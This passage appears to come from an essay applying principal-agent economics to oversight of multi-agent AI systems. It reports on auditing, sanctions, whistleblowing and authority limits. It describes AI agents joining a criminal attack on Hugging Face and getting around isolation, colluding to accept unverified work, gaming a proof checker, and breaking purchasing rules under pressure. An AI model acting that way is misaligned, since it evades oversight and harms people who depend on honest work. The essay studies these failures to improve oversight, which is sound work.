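Delegation is therefore better here. If the agent wanted 30 more instead of 10, no message from it would be credible, so the manager would do best to ignore the agent and choose 50. That choice would be wrong by 25 on average, compared with 30 under delegation.

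Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme, because an agent that faces a veto has a reason to propose what will pass instead of what it thinks is best. *Accept or Reject* reaches a different result for yes-or-no decisions, like those of someone with an approve button. In its model, an uninformed principal who listens to advice gets the same outcome as one who delegates. This implies that the button does no harm but adds no control, and that more bad projects get through the more biased the agent is.

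These results assume that the principal knows how large the conflict is. Nobody knows this for AI agents, which is a good reason to keep the power to reverse decisions. Aghion and Tirole describe an intermediate arrangement in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can stop the work later, at some loss. If reversing a project means a loss of 30, the principal steps in only when that would prevent a loss of more than 30. The arrangement suits a draft or a change to test code much better than an email to patients, which nobody can reverse.

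Baum and colleagues propose moving most of the human effort to before and after the agent's run. Beforehand, the principal writes down rules, values and limits, and specifies when the agent must stop and ask. Afterwards, the principal inspects what happened and revises the rules. Their example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Approving every reply would defeat the purpose of having a secretary, and a monthly summary would be too coarse to show that the secretary had mentioned a colleague's unpublished results to a journalist. A rule requiring approval for anything addressed to a journalist would catch that message before it was sent.

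In the model's terms, the head of the group stops trying to raise *E* across all decisions and keeps it near 100% for a few important kinds. This is probably the best use of scarce attention, but the agent may still decide whether a message triggers the rule. Where possible, ordinary software should make that decision, for example by checking the address against a list. Baum and colleagues themselves discuss the risk that such rules give people an illusion of control.

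### Who chooses the auditor?

Like an overloaded manager, the public and its regulators may have the right to intervene in AI companies, but they depend on the companies and their auditors for information. The Indian state of Gujarat had this problem with polluting factories. Its regulator could fine or close a plant, and the most polluting plants had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it mostly gave them only a formal review.

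Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative on 473 plants over two years. For a random half of the plants, they changed four things:

- Chance determined which auditor a plant had to use.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
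- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant met the pollution standard, and suspiciously many readings fell just below the limit. An audit's price was often less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors presumably hadn't taken them. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%, to about 6% of audits. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors.

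The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. With better information, the regulator regained some of its real authority without any new legal powers. Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, though other evidence from the second year suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

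### METR's terms at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack had some of the same safeguards and lacked others.

| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's experiment | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The plant | Chance | OpenAI and METR, by agreement |
| Who paid? | The plant | A central pool | No fee, but OpenAI gave free model credits |
| Who set the scope? | The regulator | The regulator | OpenAI set the dates; the two agreed on seven questions |
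| Who checked the work? | Almost nobody | An independent agency | OpenAI, which commented before publication |

The agreed questions covered what the agents did, why, and how they worked together. They excluded whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. The period covered ended on 13 July, although agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems in the following days. OpenAI added one question, which was whether the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

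METR got less access at OpenAI than it had asked for. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists what METR thought outside investigators would need, including complete transcripts, staff interviews, searches of the training data and the ability to run every model involved. At OpenAI, METR got transcripts and spoke with nine researchers, but it could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had also withdrawn that model from its own researchers. METR called its investigation "brief". It had acknowledged that a narrower investigation could establish basic facts quickly, while a full one might take months.

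OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR's private version contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed only thirty to appear word for word. In return, METR could publish the terms of the engagement and state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without a note disclosing the removal. METR stated that OpenAI had not.

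METR writes in a footnote that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that it was aware a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. It says these considerations affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR still stands by its substantive claims, and says that OpenAI was very forthcoming with answers and data.

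Critics replied that such an investigation shouldn't be called independent. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, could strike out text and could decline to invite METR next time. Some thought METR should have withdrawn when it couldn't study how the agents began to cooperate before the main attack. Others praised METR's work and blamed the terms. They suggested a law requiring companies to open their records after any incident above a set severity, much as US transport investigators examine plane crashes.

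The published report describes some 700 of OpenAI's agents joining a criminal attack, so it is hard to believe that the company suppressed the main story. OpenAI also invited METR back twice, and for the last visit it supplied a much larger set of transcripts to fix gaps that METR had pointed out in a draft. But the critics are right that METR had an incentive to go easy on OpenAI. An auditor in Gujarat who reported the truth could lose a client, and METR could lose access, which matters more to it than a fee. METR says this pressure affected how it wrote the report, and readers have no second report to compare it with. The choice of questions probably limited what the public learned more than the wording did.

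METR's concern about discouraging companies is reasonable as long as companies share information voluntarily. Like the subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model, a developer will explain less to someone who may use the explanation against it. Compulsory access would remove the overseer's need to stay on good terms with developers, but a developer forced to hand over its records might still explain them less helpfully.

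A law that only requires an outside audit would leave much of the problem in place. Gujarat already required one, certified its auditors, made plants change auditors after three years and threatened to ban those who cheated. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put auditors of public companies under a new oversight body, but Congress didn't adopt the mandatory rotation that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had recommended. When Duflo and colleagues published their results in 2013, they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives. The most important clauses in an AI audit law are therefore probably those that specify who picks the auditor, where the auditor's pay comes from and whether anyone repeats part of the audit.

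Repeating part of an audit should be easier with AI agents than with factories, because pollution can change between two visits but a stored transcript stays the same. A second team could answer the same questions from a random fifth of the records, and any disagreement would come from the auditors. This would catch a careless or overly friendly auditor, but not a company that had left the worst records out of what it gave both teams, so the auditors also need the right to search the company's systems themselves.

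## Which human safeguards work on AI agents?

Random assignment and central payment made Gujarat's auditors more honest, and the same measures would probably help at AI companies, where the auditors are also people. The effects of safeguards aimed at the agents themselves are harder to predict, because firms and governments developed those safeguards for people, who want money, fear punishment and remember past dealings.

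*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists the measures that people use against collusion and proposes an equivalent of each for AI agents. The list covers sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, auditing, market design, and governance measures such as staff rotation. It is a good starting point, but Idowu and colleagues call their analysis mainly conceptual and did not test the measures. Other researchers have tested some of them, with mixed results.

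### Sanctions

A sanction deters someone if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose cheating gains an agent 100 and the fine is 400. With a 50% chance of detection, the agent would pay an average fine of 200, which is more than it gains. Cheating becomes profitable when the chance of detection drops below 25%.

This assumes that the principal fines only guilty agents. Suppose instead that it often can't tell which agent did the damage, and fines innocent agents 30% of the time. Cheating then raises an agent's chance of a fine by only 20 percentage points. That adds 80 to its expected fines, which is less than the 100 it gains. Wrongful blame is a real risk with AI agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, points out that many individually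 reasonable actions can combine to cause harm, in which case there is no decisive step to find.

A fine also deters cheating only if the offender still exists to pay it. Idowu and colleagues note that a developer could replace a sanctioned "Model A" with a barely altered "Model A.1" that has a clean record. If the fine reached the offender only 40% of the time, the expected penalty for cheating would fall from 200 to 80, even if no one were wrongly blamed.

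A penalty also works only if the agent responds to it. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested this with a standard game from behavioural economics. Four players get 20 tokens each round and choose how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so it earns the group 1.6 but returns only 0.4 to the player who contributed it. When people could punish one another, they contributed about twelve tokens more in the final round. Language-model agents given the same option contributed 0.25 to 2.32 tokens less, depending on the model.

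*Sticky Collusion* tested fines on agents that were already colluding. The rules allowed an agent to accept the other's work only after seeing the complete log, but the log was too long to send over their channel. Each agent earned 10 points for a correct verdict, so it gained points by accepting good work without the log. The experiment then fined agents 10 points for each unverified acceptance, which cancelled the gain. The table shows how often both agents still accepted work without seeing the log.

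| Model | No fine | Fine without explanation | Fine with an audit message naming the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 83% | 66% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 98% | 86% |

For GPT-6-Luna, the explanation mattered much more than the fine. The other two models mostly carried on in spite of both.

The company that runs an agent can also be fined. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant. A state rule required suppliers to have an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the assistant's instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the models complied every time. When told that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, the same as the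 saving, Gemini 3 Flash complied 34% of the time, down from 100%, though some other models still always complied. With a likely audit and a fine of $7,200, Gemini 3 Flash complied every time again.

Deterrence theory predicts that a small fine will prevent few violations, but not that it will cause more of them. Economists have seen the same effect in people. When some daycare centres introduced a fine for late pickups, more parents came late, apparently because they treated the fine as a price. Okamoto and colleagues ran each combination only 25 times and used a single kind of purchase, so the sizes of these effects are rough. They also told the assistant to be cost-conscious, which makes it more likely to treat a fine as a price.

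News of someone else's punishment can be more effective than a threat. Grok 4.1 Fast complied with a neutrally worded rule 8% of the time when enforcement was weak. Adding news that another company had been caught and fined raised its compliance to 92%. Providing such news takes the principal almost no effort, but it hardly changed the compliance of GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model.

The best evidence for sanctions comes from *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). Two agents each ran a firm and chose how much of several goods to produce, and they often divided the market between them. When a program looked for signs of collusion in public market data and imposed penalties under published rules, severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%, with 90 runs per condition. A written ban without enforcement brought no reliable improvement. *Law in Silico*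 (2025) likewise found that simulated citizens committed fewer crimes when they expected harsher punishment, although a model playing a citizen may only be predicting what a person would do.

These results are mixed but partly fit the deterrence condition. The fines that failed were no larger than the gain, and Gemini 3 Flash complied again when the expected fine clearly exceeded the gain. But agents may also avoid sanctions if they can. *PAVE* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents chose between a group that punished free-riders and one that didn't. GPT-4o agents joined the group that punished, while reasoning models joined the other and exploited it.

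Some sanctions work even on an agent that doesn't mind them. Idowu and colleagues suggest taking away an offender's tools, shared memory or access to valuable work, and banning repeat offenders. A ban protects others by keeping the offender out, just as striking off a surgeon protects patients. It still requires an identity that the offender can't shed, and a rule that works even when some complaints are false.

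Suppose buyers complain about 5% of honest sales and 50% of dishonest ones, and a marketplace punishes only sellers with complaints above 6%. A seller could then lie in about 2% of sales without penalty. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) tested a language-model seller instructed to exploit a margin like this. The seller couldn't judge the limit, lied far too often and ruined its reputation. A seller that calculated better would do less badly, but the margin would still limit how much harm it could do without being punished.

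### Leniency and whistleblowing

Leniency programmes offer immunity to the first member of a cartel that confesses. In 2016, the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for fixing prices. MAN avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel.

The offer works by making the members race to confess. Suppose two firms each expect another 30 in profit from their cartel. If both stay silent, each expects to pay 20 in fines, so silence is worth 10. A firm that confesses alone pays nothing, loses the future profit and leaves its partner with a fine of 100. If both rush to confess, each has an even chance of being first and expects to pay 50. A firm that trusts its partner completely stays silent, because 10 is better than 0. But if *q* is the chance that the partner will confess, silence is worth

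10(1 − *q*) − 100*q*,

and confessing is worth −50*q*. Confessing is therefore better once *q* exceeds 1/6, so even a modest doubt is enough to break the cartel.

Copies of one model may have much less of this doubt. If two copies always make the same choice, either both stay silent and gain 10 each, or both confess and lose 50 each. An agent that reasoned this way would stay silent. Leniency should therefore work better when the agents are different models, as long as each tries to avoid the fine.

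Idowu and colleagues raise other problems. An agent may collude without any representation of what it is doing, and so have nothing to confess. Agents might also take turns colluding and reporting to collect the reward, or accuse honest rivals. Their main example is a proposal for pricing programs, under which the first program to cut its price is guaranteed protection of its revenue if the others retaliate. In theory, the guarantee alone breaks the cartel, so nobody has to pay out. Idowu and colleagues cite no experiment that offered leniency to language-model agents.

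Whistleblowers report wrongdoing that they need not have taken part in. They risk their jobs by doing so, so many countries protect them from retaliation and some pay them. An AI agent has no job to lose in the ordinary sense, though other agents could still refuse to work with it. It matters more whether the agent will report wrongdoing and whether anyone will act on the report.

Google DeepMind's *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* (Paglieri and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to Kumari's description in *Can AI agents police each other?* (2026), the agents had 71 mathematical problems to solve, with a shared library of finished proofs, a message board, private messages and a channel for reporting faults. Their instructions forbade cheating. They had solved 37 problems when one agent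 found a way to get worthless proofs past the automatic checker. Accepted proofs went straight into the library, where other agents could study the trick. Within about 27 minutes, agents had used it on all 34 remaining problems.

| What the agents did | Share of the 100 agents |
|---|---|
| Cheated | 9% |
| Followed the rules at first, then cheated | 5% |
| Objected | 24% |
| Never noticed | 62% |

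More agents objected to the cheating than took part in it, and nobody had told them to object. They warned others and filed fault reports, and some proposed sensible fixes to the checker. One tested the fault independently before reporting it. None of this stopped the cheating. Nobody was reading the reports as they came in, and the agents that objected had no power to remove a false proof, reopen a problem or block another agent.

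In the attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, METR found only a handful of agents that considered telling a human, and none that did. One possible reason is that the DeepMind agents were competing. The first accepted proof closed a problem to everyone else, so each accepted false proof took a problem away from honest agents. At least one agent that objected discovered the trick after losing a hard problem. OpenAI's agents lost nothing when their peers cheated. If that explains the difference, a principal could get more complaints by arranging for agents to lose something when their peers cheat, but competition also pushed some honest agents into cheating.

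The timing of a warning also matters, because agents often cheat despite it once they have seen a cheat accepted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, mostly with GPT-5.6 Luna, on programming problems with a faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated when the shared record showed a teammate's cheat but not whether it had passed, and 82% cheated when the record marked the cheat as accepted.

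Warnings could greatly reduce cheating if they came before the system accepted a cheat. When an unlabelled record contained one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Vaid suggests that the DeepMind objectors failed partly because the system had already accepted the cheat. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

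A principal could therefore withhold acceptance until the work has passed tests the agents can't see, and extend the delay if an agent complains. An agent in a race might complain just to delay a rival's honest work, so a complaint should include something a program can check. The DeepMind agent that had reproduced the fault could have met this requirement.

The model matters too. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

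### Separation of duties and rotation

When a firm separates duties, fraud requires two dishonest people, and a second person can catch the first one's mistakes. A second AI agent is a weaker check on mistakes because models often make the same ones. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Copies of one model would presumably agree even more often. So whether a copy counts as a different overseer depends on what the principal wants it to be independent of.

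| What the principal separates | Problem it addresses | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Leniency towards work the agent has just done; long exposure to the worker's arguments | Shared blind spots |
| Score | A shared reward for approving bad work | Persuasion and shared blind spots |
| Permissions | One agent acting alone | An approver that does whatever it is asked |
| Model and developer | Some shared blind spots | Errors common to most models; false information in shared files |

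A reviewer running the same model as the workers can do well when it has a separate role and the fault is visible. In one of Vaid's experiments, such a reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. This compares well with peer review in the software teams described earlier, where reviewers also had their own code to write. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 workers who saw them went on to cheat. Firms don't usually display the fraudulent invoices they reject, and an AI organisation should probably remove rejected work from view too, though Vaid hasn't tested this.

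Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either, because they can all rely on the same false evidence. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in which OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet, asked to find the list, created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents from different companies searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

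Separate permissions also fail if an agent without a permission can ask one that has it to act on its behalf. Security engineers call the second agent a confused deputy. Reid and colleagues think language models are especially prone to this, because developers generally don't train them to question whether an instruction is authorised. They recommend checking the request against the principal's current authority at every sensitive action, instead of once at the start.

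Rotation is meant to end side deals and familiarity by bringing in someone new. It didn't fix Gujarat's old audit system, where plants still chose and paid each new auditor. *Sticky Collusion* found something similar when it replaced one of two colluding AI agents with a new one. At first, the new agent always refused to accept work without the log.

When the reward had stopped, the newcomer kept refusing, but the old agent still accepted unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued, collusion often returned. Pairs running GPT-6-Luna colluded within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs with one newcomer, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. Using a different company's model for the newcomer didn't prevent this, and 69 of 90 such pairs returned to collusion.

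An AI organisation can go further than a firm by erasing both agents' memories, which ended the collusion in every case once the reward had stopped. Vaid's results also suggest that much of the cheating comes from continuing in the same conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

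Erasing memory also erases useful lessons, and it doesn't fix a rule that rewards collusion. When *Sticky Collusion* enlarged the channel to fit complete logs, the colluding agents accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. Nobody had to catch them, replace them or erase their memory first. A principal that finds its agents colluding should therefore check whether they can follow the rule before rotating them.

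### Fixed procedures and limits on authority

A legislature can't foresee every decision an agency will make, but it can set the procedures the agency must follow. In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argue that such procedures steer agencies in advance and reduce the need for monitoring and punishment. An agency that must announce a proposed rule and invite comments can't surprise the legislature with a finished policy. The legislature can also decide who gets a hearing and who has to prove what, which favours the groups it wants to protect even in disputes it didn't foresee.

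Officials follow such procedures partly because courts can overturn decisions that ignore them. With AI agents, software can block an action until the agent has completed each step. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a chatbot to arrange a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on as ordinary text, and a booking agent guesses the missing details and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had to fill in a form, an empty box for the departure airport would stop the booking. A required box for exclusions might likewise have passed the opt-out rule to the worker that wrote the hospital's reminder program.

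A procedure that exists only as an instruction is much weaker. In the purchasing experiment, Okamoto and colleagues had a user pressure the assistant with an urgent deadline. With weak enforcement and a neutrally worded rule, compliance fell to 9% or less in all twelve models. Adding an instruction to obey the law regardless of what users asked restored 100% compliance only in Qwen 3.5 Flash, and three models stayed at zero. A purchasing system that rejected uncertified suppliers would work the same way with or without a deadline.

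Procedures can also control what agents see. Sealed bids make it easier for a cartel member to undercut its partners unnoticed, and a platform can have AI agents act at the same time without seeing one another's choices. But secrecy can also keep agents from exposing a problem. In the DeepMind experiment, the messages and library that spread the trick also let other agents discover it and warn each other, so the researchers argue for open, monitored channels rather than blocking communication.

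The August 2026 framework by Reid and colleagues also lists ways to limit agents' authority. An agent that delegates a task should pass on only the permissions that task needs, and never more than it has itself. Agents should expire after a set time. The platform should cap how many can run at once and how much computing power they use. When someone stops an orchestrator, the shutdown should reach every agent it started.

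Suppose an orchestrator starts three agents, each of those starts three more, and so on for five levels. That makes 363 subordinates, and stopping only the orchestrator leaves all of them running. If the shutdown signal passes down the tree but each agent has a 5% chance of failing to receive it from the one above, an average of about 75 agents keep running, because an agent that misses the signal can't pass it on. Expiry stops these later, and a cap of 50 agents would have kept the tree small.

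These limits don't depend on what an agent wants or fears, which is a great advantage over fines and leniency. But they only work if agents can't get around them, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face attack. They also can't prevent an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately needs. For example, a news recommender can promote false articles using only the access its job requires. Reid and colleagues offer a selection of controls for companies to weigh, but for most of these limits, no experiments have yet measured how much they help.

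The ratings below compare each safeguard's likely effect on AI agents with its effect on people.

| Safeguard | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fines on the agent | Changed | No gain in cooperation in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players*, but a large fall in collusion in the markets of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues |
| Fines on the company | Changed | Small fines made some agents less compliant and large ones helped, as Okamoto and colleagues found |
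| Bans and loss of tools | Carried over, if identities last | Mostly reasoning; one marketplace simulation |
| Leniency | Lost between copies; uncertain otherwise | Theory only; Idowu and colleagues cite no test on language models |
| Whistleblowing | Changed | 24 of 100 agents objected without effect; early warnings worked for Vaid |
| Separation of duties | Changed | A copy caught nearly all visible cheats, but models share many errors |
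| Rotation | Changed | In *Sticky Collusion*, replacing one agent often failed, while erasing both memories worked once the reward had stopped |
| Fixed procedures | Carried over, and stronger when software enforces them | Written rules alone often failed; little direct testing of enforced ones |
| Limits on authority | Carried over, if agents can't get around them | Mostly reasoning, set out by Reid and colleagues; the Hugging Face attack shows that isolation can fail |
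| Planted violations | Carried over, if agents can't recognise them | Planted behaviours helped Rosu and Wang train better auditors |
| Randomly assigned auditors | Carried over | The experiment in Gujarat, which tested human auditors in another industry |

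## Can good organisation keep many imperfect agents reliable?

Most of those safeguards deal with agents that might cheat. A group can also fail when all its agents want what the principal wants, because none of them knows everything. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out the theory of such groups in a 1972 book. In *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, Radner (2018) defines a team as several decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may have different information. Such a team needs no bonuses, so its designer only has to settle who learns what, who decides what and which rules they should follow.

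### When everyone wants the same thing

Suppose two agents share a machine that can run one job an hour. Each has a job that is equally likely to be urgent (worth 10 to the principal) or routine (worth 4), and knows only about its own job. If both submit their jobs, neither runs. When both agents follow the same rule, the best rule is to submit only urgent jobs, which is worth 5 an hour on average. Assigning roles, by reserving the machine for one agent, raises the average to 7. If the agents compare jobs and run the better one, the average is 8.5. Comparing jobs thus adds 1.5 an hour over assigning roles, so it is worthwhile only if the time and effort it takes are worth less than that to the principal.

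Copies of one model tend to follow the same rule when nobody has given them roles. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that managed job queues on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests. In another experiment, 30 agents started on a software project at the same moment, and 18 gave their working copy of the code the same name. Anthropic expects more variety in real deployments, where agents have different histories and don't all run Claude, but still less than among people.

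A team can also divide its work by difficulty. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, explains why a firm might have a hierarchy even if nobody in it needed watching. Matching each problem with someone who can solve it is hard, so production workers learn to handle the common problems and pass the rest up to specialists.

Suppose a help desk gets 100 requests, of which 20 are hard. A small model costs 1 per request and can solve the easy ones. A large model costs 10 per request and can solve them all, and passing a request from the small model to the large one costs 2. Sending everything to the large model costs 1,000. Having the small model try every request first and pass on the 20 hard ones costs 100 + 20 × (10 + 2) = 340.

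The saving depends on the small model passing on the requests it can't handle. If it answers five of the hard requests wrongly and passes on the other 15, the desk spends 280 plus the cost of five mistakes. If each mistake costs more than 144, it is cheaper to send everything to the large model.

AI agents change this calculation in two ways. First, Garicano's workers specialise partly because learning is expensive, but a company can copy a trained model immediately, so every agent could have the same knowledge as the best one. The remaining reason for the hierarchy is that large models cost more to run. Second, Anthropic notes that for agents, passing on context costs about as much as acting on it. If passing a request up cost 10 instead of 2, the hierarchy would cost 500. It would still be worth having, but agents would have less reason to hold the long meetings people use to agree on a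 plan.

### Facts that never reach the group

Agents that share a goal may still fail to tell one another what matters. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same three good points about the first candidate. The second has four equally good points, but each agent knows only one, and each knows a different one. Each agent therefore prefers the first candidate, although together they know enough to prefer the second.

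Anthropic tested groups of four agents on problems like this, with 400 trials per model. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. The other models' groups did so between 17% and 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts got nearly every problem right. Human groups make the same mistake, because discussion tends to settle on what everyone already knows.

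A designer could have each agent write down the facts it has before any agent states a preference, although Anthropic doesn't report trying this. When all the facts fit into one context window, it is simpler to give them to one agent, because several agents would first have to share what they know.

Groups of agents do better when the parts of their work don't depend on one another. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security holes in 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 holes using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the group's findings were in places where Anthropic hadn't told the independent agents to look. Counting only the core code, Anthropic considers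 the two methods comparable in tokens per hole. The two methods had only 12 findings in common, so a company that wanted to find as many holes as possible would use both.

Building one product together was much harder. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours making a text-based fantasy game. It measured how many of their proposed code changes ended up in the finished program, and how much the typical agent worked on files that others had also written. Five models behaved quite differently:

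| Model | Changes that got into the program | Work on shared files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large groups | Some, but changes often conflicted and agents abandoned them |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Very little, as agents mostly kept to their own files |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Most | A relatively large amount |

Eighty agents running Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes but completed few. The newer models avoided this waste, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely by not collaborating. All the games were still bad, with confusing screens and no allowance for human speed.

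Anthropic also varied how the groups were organised. Some formed their own teams, some had prescribed roles, and some had a chief executive who assigned the work. The structure made little difference. Similarly, rearranging the agents in Shen and colleagues' consultancy hardly changed the scores. Anthropic's games were so poor that they might not have shown the benefits of a better structure. Still, assigning roles to agents probably won't help a company much.

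### Sharing out the result

Incentives become a problem again when agents bear the burden of their own effort but share the reward. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies a team whose members can see their total output but not who produced it.

Suppose each hour of work adds 20 to the output, and working *h* hours puts a burden of *h*² on the agent, in the same units. The tenth hour adds about as much burden as output, so ten hours is the best amount, and the net gain is 200 − 100 = 100 per agent. If *n* agents share the output equally, each receives 20/*n* for an hour's work and stops after 10/*n* hours.

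| Agents sharing equally | Hours each works | Gain per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 5 | 75 |
| 5 | 2 | 36 |
| 10 | 1 | 19 |

Unequal shares don't solve the problem. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives the full proof. Because the team can't tell who slacked, it can give every agent the full incentive only by making each one lose 1 whenever output falls by 1. Ten agents would then have to lose 10 between them. But if they always divide the whole output among themselves, a fall of 1 in output reduces their total pay by only 1.

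Someone outside the team can fix this by keeping whatever output isn't paid to the agents. With ten agents, the best output is 2,000. The outsider promises each agent 110 if output reaches 2,000 and nothing if it falls short. An agent who expects the others to work ten hours will do the same, since that costs 100 and earns 110. The outsider keeps the remaining 900. Holmstrom sees this as a role for the principal that doesn't involve monitoring, and as a reason firms whose owners and workers are partly separate may do better than partnerships.

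The arrangement is fragile, though. The outsider would gain by secretly paying one agent to work an hour less, because output would then be 1,980 and nobody would get the bonus. Accidents are a problem too. If each agent does its part 99% of the time, ten agents reach the target about 90% of the time, but a hundred reach it only 37%.

AI agents usually own none of what they produce, so the human principal already holds the residual. Training scores also don't have to sum to a fixed total. A developer can give each of ten agents the whole group's score, which a partnership can't do with money. But then each agent's score mostly reflects the others' work. If all contribute equally and vary independently, an agent in a group of ten accounts for a tenth of the variation in its score, and an agent in a group of 100 for a hundredth. The developer may therefore need many runs to learn which behaviour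 helped. Holmstrom's limit still applies in full if the principal rewards agents from a fixed pool, such as a set amount of computing time.

### What reputation needs

*Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) names Holmstrom's outsider and repeated dealings as simple remedies that work when slacking is a team's only problem. The paper's example from professional cycling shows why slacking may not be the only problem, since riders can make every effort and still support the wrong person. The sprinter Mark Cavendish complained that team managers once had riders work for an overall contender who was unwell, on a day when Cavendish was strong.

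Repeated dealings support relational contracts, which *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) defines as informal agreements that the parties keep because they value the future relationship. The paper shows that the temptation to break such an agreement depends on whether the parties belong to the same firm. For example, a supplier who doesn't get a promised bonus may be able to sell the goods to someone else, whereas an employee can't, because the firm owns the goods.

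Suppose a company rents out AI reviewers, and a client's business is worth 20 a month to it. The company could save 30 this month by running a careless review, but the client would find out before the next month and leave. If each further month is worth 0.8 of the one before, the future business is worth 16 + 12.8 + … = 80, so the company does better by working honestly. But if it can return under a new name, and clients connect it with its past only a quarter of the time, carelessness loses it an average of 20 and saves 30. Clients have to make the connection at least 37.5% of the time for carelessness not to pay.

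In this example, the company has the reputation, and its agents needn't care about money or remember anything. In 1990, the economist David Kreps similarly argued that a firm's name can carry a reputation that outlasts its employees, as long as whoever controls the name gains by protecting that reputation. Relying on a company's reputation suits AI agents well, since a single agent may exist for only an hour, but it requires the company to stay identifiable and to bear the consequences of what its agents do.

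Agents also need memory, or a record they can trust, to rely on other people's promises. A principal might promise not to mark an agent down for reporting that a task is impossible. An employee can remember whether the boss kept such a promise last time, but an agent that starts afresh each time has only its training and whatever evidence the principal gives it. Storing more history would help, but *Sticky Collusion* found that stored history also kept bad deals going. A reasonable compromise would be to keep records of who kept which promises and delete the rest of the conversation.

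Some models can judge others' reliability without outside help. In an Anthropic experiment, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout regularly lied, and nobody warned the agent. The reports overlapped, so the agent could find the liar by noticing contradictions. As that scout lied more often, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. A shared record of past lies might have helped the Sonnet models, but real agents, which Anthropic describes as having "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to", rarely have one.

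### Must everyone approve?

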